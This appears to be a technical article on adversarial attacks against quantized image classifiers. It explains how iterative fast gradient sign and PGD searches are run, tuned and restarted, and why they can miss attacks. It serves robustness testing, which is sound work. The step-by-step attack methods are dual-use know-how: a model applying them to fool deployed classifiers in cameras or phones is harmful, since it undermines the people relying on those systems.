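# Iterative fast gradient sign attacks on quantized neural networks, and the attacks they miss

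## Adversarial examples and integer arithmetic in neural networks

An adversarial example is an input that differs very slightly from an ordinary one but that a neural network misclassifies. Such examples became widely known in image recognition in 2013 and 2014, when researchers found that changes too faint for a person to see could change the label a network gave an image. Searching for them is now a standard way to test a classifier's robustness to small disturbances. The iterative fast gradient sign method (IFGSM), a common tool for this search, changes every pixel of an image in small steps, each in the direction that increases the network's error.

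The method was developed on networks that compute with floating-point numbers, which are fine-grained enough to treat as real numbers. Many networks on phones, cameras and other small devices are instead quantized. Their weights and intermediate values are integers of a few bits, and every layer rounds its results.

### Scores, loss and gradient

An image classifier takes a list x of n pixel values and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as class probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the network's answer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the standard name "logits" for the scores before softmax.

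The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on an input whose correct class y is known. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write as

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose a network with three classes returns the scores 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Its probability is then 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If some change to the image swaps the first two scores, the probability falls to 0.24 and the loss rises to 1.41.

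An attack changes the image to increase the loss and keeps the weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights to reduce the loss. The attack needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an image with n pixels, this gradient is n numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation computes all n in one pass by applying the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. The gradient therefore takes little compute, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

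The same paper gives a simple explanation of why tiny changes do so much damage. A neuron computes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n. For an image of 784 pixels, that is 784 times the effect of changing one pixel of average weight by ε.

### What counts as an attack

An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so the definition needs a bound. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call x′ an adversarial example for an original input x when the distance between the two is at most some small ε and the network misclassifies x′. The assumption is that so small a change can't alter what the picture really shows. For IFGSM the distance is the l-infinity distance, the largest change to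 any single pixel:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

The inputs that satisfy this condition form the l-infinity ball of radius ε around x. This ball is a box in which each pixel can vary independently from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, so an attack may change one pixel or all of them by the full ε. Any wrong class counts, which makes the attack untargeted (a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class). By this definition, an image the network already misclassifies is its own adversarial example, at distance zero. Many papers count attacks only on correctly classified images, which changes the percentages they report.

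An attack has succeeded when the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, is negative. In the example above, the margin falls from 1 to −1. With two classes, the loss equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so it rises whenever the margin falls. With more classes, the loss can rise while the margin stays the same. If the scores go from 2, 1, 0 to 2, 1, 1, with the correct class listed first, the loss climbs from 0.41 to 0.55 but the margin stays at 1. A rising loss therefore does not guarantee that the search is getting closer to a wrong answer. Some papers define "margin" differently. *MMA Training* (2018), for instance, uses it for the distance from the input to the nearest point where the classification flips.

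Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the ball contains no adversarial example. If a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly and 40 of those 950 admit an attack, its standard accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 91%. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers. No known method keeps the running time manageable in the worst case as networks grow. In practice, people run attacks and report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. That share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attacks can miss adversarial examples.

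### The ball as a finite grid

If pixels were real numbers, the ball would contain infinitely many points. In a stored greyscale image, though, each pixel is usually an 8-bit whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). When ε is a whole number too, a pixel can take at most 2ε + 1 values inside the ball, and an image of n pixels gives at most

(2ε + 1)ⁿ

points, the original included. (For a colour image, n counts the red, green and blue values separately.)

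MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784. With ε = 1, each pixel may go up or down by one grey level or stay the same, so the grid has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ points, about 10³⁷⁴. With ε = 2 the limit is about 10⁵⁴⁸. The true count is lower because black pixels can't get darker or white ones brighter, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe MNIST images as essentially binary. But even if every pixel were fully black or fully white, and so had only two possible values, ε = 1 would still leave 2⁷⁸⁴ points, about 10²³⁶.

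So any given image either has an attack or doesn't, and a computer could in principle find out by trying every point. Carlini and colleagues mention brute-force enumeration as a theoretical possibility but add that the exact calculation is usually intractable. For MNIST, a machine that checked a trillion images a second for the age of the universe would get through fewer than 10³⁰, far too few to finish the search.

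Units cause some confusion because many papers scale pixels to the range from 0 to 1, where one grey level is 1/255. The ε of 8/255 that Croce and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, is eight levels. An ε of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, but a stored pixel can change by at most 25 because it holds only whole levels. An attack that treats pixels as real numbers must therefore round its result, and *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) warns that the rounded image may no longer fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner also round, and when rounding spoils an attack, they repair it by changing one pixel at a time. Pixel rounding affects attacks on floating-point networks just as much, but a quantized network also rounds inside every layer.

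### How a quantized network computes

Quantized networks use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed place for the binary point. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) represents each number with B bits, F of them for the fractional part, so that a stored integer q stands for the real number q/2^F. With B = 8 and F = 4, the integers run from −128 to 127 and stand for values from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. A weight w is stored as rnd(2^F·w), where rnd rounds to an integer. At F = 4, a weight of 0.3 becomes rnd(4.8) = 5, which stands for 0.3125. Biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its sum, are converted the same way.

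Each neuron then computes its output from the integers of the layer before:

output = clamp( bias + ((Σ weightⱼ · inputⱼ) >> F), 0, 2^F·N ).

1. Multiply every incoming integer by its stored weight.
2. Sum the products.
3. Shift the sum right by F bits (the ">>" in the formula), which divides it by 2^F and drops the remainder. Both factors of each product carry a scale of 2^F, so the sum carries that scale twice, and the shift removes the surplus.
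4. Add the stored bias.
5. Clamp the result: anything below 0 becomes 0, and anything above 2^F·N becomes 2^F·N, where N is the cap that the original network places on its neurons.

The sum is exact if the hardware keeps it in a wide enough register. A product of two 8-bit numbers needs up to 16 bits, and adding 784 such products takes up to 10 more. The shift is therefore the only step that loses information that a real-number calculation with the same stored weights would keep.

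A single neuron with one input is enough to show the loss. Suppose F = 2, the weight is 0.75 (stored as 3), and the bias is zero.

| Stored input | Stands for | Product | After the shift | Stands for | Real-number result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 12 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 15 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 18 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.125 |

Raising the neuron's input from 4 to 5 doesn't change its output, but raising it from 5 to 6 changes the output by a full step. In floating point, the output would rise by 0.1875 each time.

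The table depends on the rounding rule. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, round to the nearest integer, with ties going away from zero, which would make the three outputs 3, 4 and 5. For negative sums, Giacobbe and colleagues describe their truncation as rounding towards zero, but the arithmetic shift that implements it rounds down, so −15 shifted by two bits gives −4, not −3. Because the bias is added after the shift, such a discrepancy can survive the clamp and reach the next layer. A tester needs to know which rule the deployed code actually follows, because even the handling of ties can matter. Jacob and colleagues report that a processor instruction that broke ties upward caused a significant loss of accuracy.

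Integers also make ties between classes far more likely. With F = 2 and N = 7, a clamped score can take only 29 values, from 0 to 28, so the correct class and a rival can easily get the same score. Giacobbe and colleagues count a tie as correct, whereas *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) treats a margin of zero as an error. If success is defined as a negative margin, a tie does not count as a successful attack.

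Some quantized networks scale their numbers by factors other than powers of two. Jacob and colleagues' scheme represents a real number r as r = S(q − Z), where S is any positive scale and Z is the integer that represents zero. Google adopted this scheme in TensorFlow Lite, its library for phones. Setting S = 1/2^F and Z = 0 gives the rule above.

### Where integer networks come from and why people use them

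Engineers make quantized networks in two ways. In post-training quantization, they train an ordinary floating-point network and convert its weights afterwards. The quantized network behaves similarly to the original, but not identically. In quantization-aware training, the forward pass imitates integer arithmetic while the network learns, but the weights stay in floating point so that training can adjust them by small amounts. Jacob and colleagues found that converting after training works well enough for large networks but makes small ones much less accurate, for instance when a few outlying weights stretch the range and leave all the others with coarse steps. Training with simulated rounding kept their 8-bit version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at 74.9% accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection, against 76.4% in floating point. In their face-attribute classifier, the relative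 loss of precision rose from about 1% with 8-bit weights and activations to 14% with 4 bits for both.

In exchange, the network becomes smaller and faster. An 8-bit network takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, and Jacob and colleagues measured up to 50% less running time for object detection on the phone chips of 2017. The speedup depends on the hardware, and they found a smaller one on a chip with better floating-point circuits. *Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhao, Liu and Li, 2020) reports a doubling of speed on graphics processors and cites consistency across platforms as another advantage. The order of addition can slightly change a floating-point sum, but not an integer sum without overflow. A tester can therefore reproduce an attack on an integer network bit for bit on any machine that follows the same rounding rule.

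### What the attacker may do

This kind of test assumes a white-box attacker, one with complete knowledge of the network. For a quantized network, that means knowing the layers, the stored integers, the bit widths and the rounding rule. Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption with a principle from cryptography, that security shouldn't depend on keeping the design secret. A network that is robust against an attacker who knows everything is also robust against one who knows less. When a company tests its own network, the assumption is true because the tester has the network on disk.

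The attacker can change only the network's input pixels, and only within the ball. Flipping bits in the stored weights can also sabotage a device, but Carlini and colleagues place it outside the study of adversarial examples. A network that passes a test limited to input changes may still be vulnerable to bit flips.

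## How to run the iterative fast gradient sign method

FGSM, the one-step attack on which IFGSM builds, treats the loss near the original image as a linear function of the pixels. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x, and δ for the change to the image. The approximation is

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attack only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every |δᵢ| at or below ε. Each pixel appears in a single term, and the ball lets each pixel vary independently of the others, so the problem splits into n problems with one pixel each. The term gᵢδᵢ can't exceed ε·|gᵢ|. It reaches that value at δᵢ = +ε if gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. If gᵢ is zero, the pixel makes no difference and the usual convention leaves it alone. The solution is therefore

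δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Goodfellow and colleagues derived the attack this way. It costs one backpropagation. The size of each gradient component drops out because the bound gives every pixel its own allowance, and even a pixel with a tiny gradient adds something to the loss by using all of it.

A pixel at 254 can't rise by two levels, so the result still needs clipping to the range from 0 to 255. The clipped solution is still optimal, since a linear term on a shortened interval has its maximum at one of the ends.

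For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst image in the ball because the margin is exactly linear in the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 (about 64 grey levels) raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. But a deep network is not linear, so the gradient at x may poorly predict the loss at x + δ. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. This is a good reason to take a smaller step and recompute the gradient.

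### The update and the clipping rule

Kurakin and colleagues call IFGSM the basic iterative method. It starts from the original image, X₀ = x, and repeats

X_{N+1} = Clip{ X_N + α · sign(∇J(X_N, y)) },

where α is the step size and the gradient comes from the current image X_N. The clipping works on each pixel separately:

Clip{X′}ᵢ = min{ 255, xᵢ + ε, max{ 0, xᵢ − ε, X′ᵢ } }.

The inner maximum raises a pixel that is below 0 or xᵢ − ε, and the outer minimum lowers one that is above 255 or xᵢ + ε. Here xᵢ is the original pixel, not the pixel from the previous step, so its total change can't exceed ε however many steps the attack runs.

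Take an image of three pixels with values (100, 3, 254), and let ε = 2 and α = 1. The pixel values may range from 98 to 102, 1 to 5, and 252 to 255, respectively. Suppose the gradient has the following signs at the first three steps.

| Step | Gradient signs | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, −, +) | (101, 2, 255) | (101, 2, 255) |
| 2 | (+, −, +) | (102, 1, 256) | (102, 1, 255) |
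| 3 | (−, −, +) | (101, 0, 256) | (101, 1, 255) |

The second step reaches (102, 1, 255), where FGSM would have gone in one step. There the gradient for the first pixel has changed sign, so the third step moves that pixel back to 101. FGSM could not have produced the resulting image, because it moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the end of its allowed range.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level and the number of iterations to min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), with ε in grey levels.

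| ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The rule is a heuristic, meant to let the attack reach the edge of the ε-ball with a manageable amount of computation. The formula doesn't specify how to round the number of steps, which matters at small ε. At ε = 1, rounding down or to the nearest integer gives a single step of size 1, which is FGSM. Anyone who tests at ε = 1 and wants an iterative attack has to set the number of steps by hand.

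### The ImageNet comparison of 2016

Kurakin and colleagues compared one-step and iterative attacks on Inception v3, then a leading image classifier, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and ε from 2 to 128. Even at ε = 2, FGSM halved the share of images that the network classified correctly. Raising ε to 32 made little further difference. Beyond that, accuracy fell towards zero, but by then the changes were so large that people couldn't recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method fooled the network more often than FGSM for ε below 48, but raising ε further didn't improve it.

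They also tried a targeted variant, the iterative least-likely-class method. It picks the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original image and steps in the direction that reduces the loss for that class:

X_{N+1} = Clip{ X_N − α · sign(∇J(X_N, y_LL)) }.

The purpose was to get more interesting mistakes on a dataset with many similar classes, such as a dog taken for an aeroplane instead of one breed of sled dog taken for another. The variant also turned out to be the strongest of the attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give figures for versions of the same network that they trained themselves. This is the share of images still classified correctly:

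| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Basic iterative | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

On unmodified images, accuracy was 76.8% for the network in the FGSM row, which had trained for a shorter time, and 78.3% for the network in the other two rows. At ε = 16, the basic iterative method failed on 25.9% of the images, while the least-likely-class method failed on only 0.7% with the same network and the same ε-ball. So the basic method missed an existing attack on at least 25% of all the images. Kurakin and colleagues had noted that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

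The stronger argument for iterating came from adversarial training, which mixes attacked images into the training data. A network trained on one-step least-likely-class attacks kept 73.9% accuracy against that attack at ε = 16, but only 1.5% against the iterative version. A tester who ran only the one-step attack would have called that network robust. A network trained on FGSM images even did better on FGSM images at ε = 16 than on unmodified ones, classifying 87.0% and 76.6% correctly. Kurakin and colleagues explain that the one-step change is so predictable that the network learns to read the true label from it. They found no such effect with iterative attacks.

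These were undefended networks or early defences, and the settings above date from the same year. Later work has changed most of them.

### Why the step uses only the sign

Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, report that on MNIST most components of the plain gradient lie between 0.00001 and 0.0001, for pixels scaled to the range from 0 to 1. Multiplied by an ε of 0.3, such a component moves a pixel by less than a hundredth of a grey level. It is easy to leave out the sign function by mistake, because it is missing from the FGSM formula in Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, a guide to a widely used collection of attack code. Implementing that formula as printed would produce an attack that barely changes the image. With the sign, α is the exact distance each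 pixel moves, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give this as their reason for using it.

Using only the sign of the gradient discards information about which pixels matter most. This does no harm in FGSM, where every pixel moves to its limit anyway. In IFGSM, a pixel whose gradient hovers around zero takes the same size step as one that strongly affects the loss, and it may jump back and forth. Liu and Tsang divide the gradient by its largest component, multiply it by a whole number b and round each component to a nonzero integer, so that important pixels take longer steps. The "quantized" in their title refers to this gradient, not to the network. With b = 1 the method is ordinary IFGSM. They found that larger values of b made the attack stronger on several datasets, particularly when it had few steps.

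Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, replace the sign with Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's step by the recent history of its gradient. They found Adam less sensitive than the sign to the step size, but the sign did better in some cases, such as on networks whose neurons saturate.

### Step size and number of steps

The number of steps times the step size α must be at least ε, because a pixel starting from the original image needs ε/α steps to reach the edge of the ball. Otherwise, the attack searches a smaller ball than the stated one. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that on tabular cybersecurity data, an iterative attack with a step size of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM and overtook it only at step sizes of 0.05 and above.

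Steps can also be too large. A sign step always moves a pixel by the full α, so near a peak of the loss the attack can keep jumping from one side to the other. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that such steps may not converge even on convex problems, which are the easy case in optimisation. Common step sizes lie between the two extremes. Gowal and colleagues give ε/10 as typical, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of ε/4, enough to cover the distance from the centre to the edge five times.

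For stored 8-bit images, a step of a whole number of grey levels, such as α = 1, also avoids rounding. A step of ε/10 at ε = 2 is only a fifth of a grey level, so it would need rounding. At ε = 1, the only sensible whole-number step is 1.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, avoid the choice by letting the step shrink. Their Auto-PGD works as follows:

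1. Start with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball at once.
2. At preset checkpoints, count how many steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
3. If fewer than 75% did, halve the step. Also halve it if the step stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss so far hasn't improved since.
4. After each halving, continue from the best image found so far.

Each update also keeps part of the previous movement (momentum). Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step attacks (steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. On average, it left 54.0% of images correctly classified, only slightly fewer than the 54.8% left by the fixed-step attack that most often did best (ε/4 with momentum). A sensible fixed step is usually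 close to good enough, but it can be wrong for a particular network.

The number of steps needed also depends on the network. Croce and Hein saw the loss level off after a few iterations at most fixed step sizes, and they warn against judging an attack by its number of steps. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the number of steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack only from 57.4% to 57.2%. But *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) increased the steps from 10 to 100 on 42 image encoders, with five restarts each time, and measured robustness fell by 27.7 percentage points on one encoder and by 1.7 on another. Its ε was 0.375 of a grey level, so its attacks apply to real-valued inputs, not stored images. The practical approach is to keep doubling the number of steps until the result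 stops changing.

### Random starts

IFGSM always starts at the original image, so if the network's arithmetic is reproducible, repeating a failed run will follow the same path and fail again. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues use it, is the same procedure started from a random point in the ball. When pixel values are whole grey levels, the tester can choose this point by adding a random integer between −ε and ε to each pixel and clipping the result to the range from 0 to 255.

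A random start needs more steps because a pixel that begins at xᵢ − ε is 2ε away from the opposite edge, and the 2016 rule allows at most 1.25ε steps of one grey level. At ε = 1 with a single step, a pixel that starts one level below its original value can only return to that value. Mądry and colleagues use 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST at ε = 0.3, which can move a pixel by at most 0.4, also less than the full 0.6.

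Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. They conclude that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better than PGD. Restarts still help, as the following table shows. It gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained MNIST network, which correctly classifies 98.8% of unmodified images and 95.6% of FGSM images.

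| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

An image counts as broken if any start succeeds, so a small difference in the final loss can change the result for images near the decision boundary. Here, 20 starts of 40 steps found more attacks than one start of 100 steps, but took eight times as many steps in total.

The gain from restarts varies between networks. *Using Pre-Training* reports an outside evaluation that used 1,000 restarts of 100 steps and lowered accuracy to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images, several points below the result from one start. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), going from 5 restarts to 20 lowered accuracy by only about 0.2%. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found higher success rates with three random starts on all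 four image datasets. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the loss and the step size with a single start, then using the remaining computing time for restarts. It also makes sense to include the original image as a starting point, since this adds only one run.

### Which loss to increase

Cross-entropy is the default. Write zᵢ for the score of class i and pᵢ for its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then

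∇J = Σ pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over all wrong classes i.

With cross-entropy loss, the attack raises the logit of every wrong class relative to that of the correct one, in proportion to the probability the network gives that wrong class. The margin loss, max zᵢ − z_y over the wrong classes, is the negative of the margin and raises only the highest-scoring wrong class relative to the correct one. With two classes, the gradients of the two losses point the same way, so every sign step is identical as long as the computer can represent both gradients. With more classes, the steps can differ. Cross-entropy may raise classes that will never overtake the correct one, while the margin loss may target a class that is harder to push past the correct one than another would be.

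Cross-entropy has a numerical weakness as well. When the network is very confident, every pᵢ in the sum is close to zero, and floating-point arithmetic may round the gradient to exactly zero. The sign is then zero and the pixel stays put. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves every answer of the network unchanged, but for scores of 2, 1 and 0 it cuts the cross-entropy from 0.41 to 0.00005. Croce and Hein therefore propose a loss that ignores the scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

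DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. It equals −0.5 for the scores 2, 1, 0 and also for 20, 10, 0. It needs at least three classes.

No loss was strongest in every comparison. Gowal and colleagues found cross-entropy and the margin loss about equal on most networks. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was slightly stronger, with 93.2% of images still classified correctly after 40 steps, against 94.0% for a margin-type loss from Carlini and Wagner. Across Croce and Hein's 43 networks, Auto-PGD left 54.0% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. Their collection includes defences that make gradients vanish, which probably explains part of the gap. Running the attack once with cross-entropy and once with a loss based on score differences covers both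 cases but takes twice the computation.

### Targeted or untargeted

Aiming at one class at a time can do better than an untargeted attack, even when any wrong class counts as a success. Gowal and colleagues show why with a small example, in which the input is a single number and the network has three classes with linear scores. Moving right raises the score of the first rival, which never overtakes the correct class inside the ball, while moving left raises the score of the second rival, which does. An untargeted attack on the margin loss that starts in the right half moves right and fails. With two random starts, the untargeted attack succeeds 75% of the time, whereas two runs, one aimed at each rival, always succeed.

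They repeated the test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an attack existed, the untargeted version with two starts found it in 96.16% of cases, or in 92.39% when only one wrong class could overtake the correct one. They prove that for linear classifiers, one run targeting each wrong class finds the best attack in the ball, but the proof doesn't apply to deep networks. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, accuracy was 88.36% under the attack with a new target at each restart and 88.21% under a carefully tuned untargeted attack.

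With ten classes, running the attack once per wrong class takes nine runs, which is practical. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so targeting only the highest-scoring wrong classes, as Gowal and colleagues suggest, keeps the number of runs manageable.

### When to stop

The last image of a run isn't necessarily the best one. In the three-pixel example, the network might misclassify (102, 1, 255) and then classify (101, 1, 255) correctly, and a test of only the final image would report a failure. *Unlabeled Data* checks for success at every step of every restart. This adds almost no computation, because the pass through the network that computes the next gradient also gives the scores.

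If the goal is only to find out whether an attack exists, the search can stop at the first negative margin. Otherwise, it should keep the image with the lowest margin so far, not the one with the highest loss, to record how close the attack came to causing a misclassification. Either way, the margin has to be computed on the image rounded to whole grey levels.

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass. For 10,000 images, 100 steps and 20 restarts, that makes 20 million of each if no attack succeeds, though stopping early avoids most of them on a fragile network. The tester then merges the runs image by image, counting an image as attacked if any start, loss or target class succeeded. Averaging the success rates of separate runs gives a lower figure and overstates the network's robustness, even against the attacks already found.

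## Why a failed search does not show that a network is robust

An image on which every run fails may really be robust, or it may have an attack that the runs didn't find. Twenty runs of 100 steps test about 2,000 images, while at ε = 1 the ball around an MNIST digit can hold up to 3⁷⁸⁴. Following the gradient selects those 2,000 far better than random guessing would, but a network could give the same scores and gradients at all of them and still misclassify another image in the ball. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states as a proposition that failure to find an error does not imply robustness, for any randomized attack that tests N points and declares the network safe if it finds none.

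### What "sound" and "complete" mean

An attack is sound if every adversarial example it reports is real. It is complete if it reports an adversarial example whenever the ball contains one. IFGSM is sound as long as the tester checks each reported image with one forward pass through the actual network, but it is not complete.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove robustness. It is sound if it calls an image robust only when the ball contains no attack. A complete verifier also always returns a definite yes or no, given enough time (Sidibomma and Samavi, 2026, *Cascading Robustness Verification*). Many verifiers are sound but incomplete. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) explains that these use an outer approximation, a set containing all the scores that images in the ball can produce, and usually others. If the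 correct class has the highest score throughout this set, the image is robust. Otherwise, the network may be vulnerable, or the approximation may be too loose.

Giacobbe and colleagues call both approximate verifiers and a gradient method "incomplete", but the two fail differently. The verifiers can't produce attacks, while the gradient method can miss them.

| Method | The ball contains an attack | The ball contains none |
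|---|---|---|
| IFGSM or PGD | Finds an attack or finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Sound but incomplete verifier | Gives no proof | Gives a proof or gives none |
| Sound and complete verifier, with enough time | Finds an attack | Gives a proof |

An image remains undecided when the attack finds no adversarial example and the incomplete verifier cannot prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports a classifier for small ImageNet pictures that had an error rate of 90.88% under PGD at ε = 1/255. An incomplete verifier could guarantee only that the worst-case error rate was no higher than 93.87%. The remaining 3% of images are undecided because a complete verifier was too slow for that network.

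### A slope that leads away from the attack

A network with one input pixel is enough to defeat IFGSM. Scale the pixel so that the original is x = 0 and the ball is the interval from −1 to 1, and let the margin between two classes be

m(x) = 1 − 0.5x − 5.5·max(0, −x − 0.5).

The last term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of neuron that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. When x is above −0.5, this ReLU outputs zero, and the margin falls slowly as x increases. When x is below −0.5, the ReLU is active, the formula becomes m(x) = 3.75 + 5x, and the margin falls steeply as x decreases.

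| x | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(x) | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

At the original image the slope is −0.5, so IFGSM moves right to lower the margin. The slope stays negative all the way to x = 1, where the search ends with a margin of 0.5. It finds no attack, although every x below −0.75 is a successful attack. More steps or a different step size wouldn't help, because the search moves right from every point between −0.5 and 1. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss changes nothing either, since there are only two classes.

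A random start succeeds only if it lands to the left of −0.5, where the slope leads down to −1. Tjeng and colleagues call the set of starting points that lead to an attack its basin of attraction. Here the basin covers a quarter of the interval, so a uniform random start succeeds with probability 1/4. The probability that ten starts all fail is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

The odds get much worse if several pixels must all start in the right place. Take k pixels and let the margin be

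m(x₁) + … + m(xₖ) + 1.25(k − 1).

Each pixel's gradient depends only on that pixel, so the pixel moves to −1 if it starts below −0.5 and to 1 otherwise. If every pixel reaches −1, the margin is −1.25 and the attack succeeds. If even one ends at 1, the margin is at least 0.5 and the attack fails.

| Pixels that must start below −0.5 | One start succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds | Starts needed for a 95% chance |
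|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 94% | 11 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 48% | 47 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1% | about 3,070 |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | about 3.1 million |

This is an extreme case, because real attacks seldom depend on every pixel. Without the added constant, only 225 of an image's 784 pixels would need to start below −0.5, which would happen in about one random start in a hundred. So the number of restarts a tester needs depends on the shape of the network's margin, which the tester doesn't know.

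The same thing happens on trained networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* describes an MNIST digit for which an exact search finds an attack that PGD misses because the gradient in most of the perturbation ball leads away from it.

### Corners and cycling

FGSM normally ends in a corner of the ball, and so does IFGSM if the gradient signs stay the same. But a ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so its margin may be lowest inside the ball, where several linear pieces meet.

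Suppose the margin on the interval from −1 to 1 is m(x) = |x − 0.5| − 0.1, which is negative only between 0.4 and 0.6. Starting from 0, FGSM jumps to x = 1, where the margin is 0.4, and fails. IFGSM with a step of 0.25 reaches 0.5 on its second step and succeeds. With a step of 1/3, it alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, where the margin is about 0.07, and never reaches a negative margin. Halving the step would end the cycle, because the next point would be 0.5. Auto-PGD's shrinking step protects against this kind of failure, but not against the misleading slope in the first example.

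### Flat losses

The cross-entropy gradient of a very confident network can round to zero, and rounding can misdirect the attack even before that. To compute the gradient, code usually subtracts 1 from the probability of the correct class. In 32-bit floating point with two classes, that probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, so the correct class's score no longer contributes to the gradient. The attack still raises the score of the wrong class but no longer lowers that of the correct one, so it may move in a worse direction. At margins above about 100, the probability of the wrong class rounds to zero, which makes the whole gradient zero and stops the attack. The margin loss avoids both problems because it uses the scores directly.

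The network itself can also be flat. If a pixel affects the scores only through ReLUs that are off, or through neurons that have reached their cap, a small change to that pixel has no effect. The search may be in a flat region with an attack just outside it. Rounding adds many more of these regions in quantized networks.

### Gradients hidden by a defence

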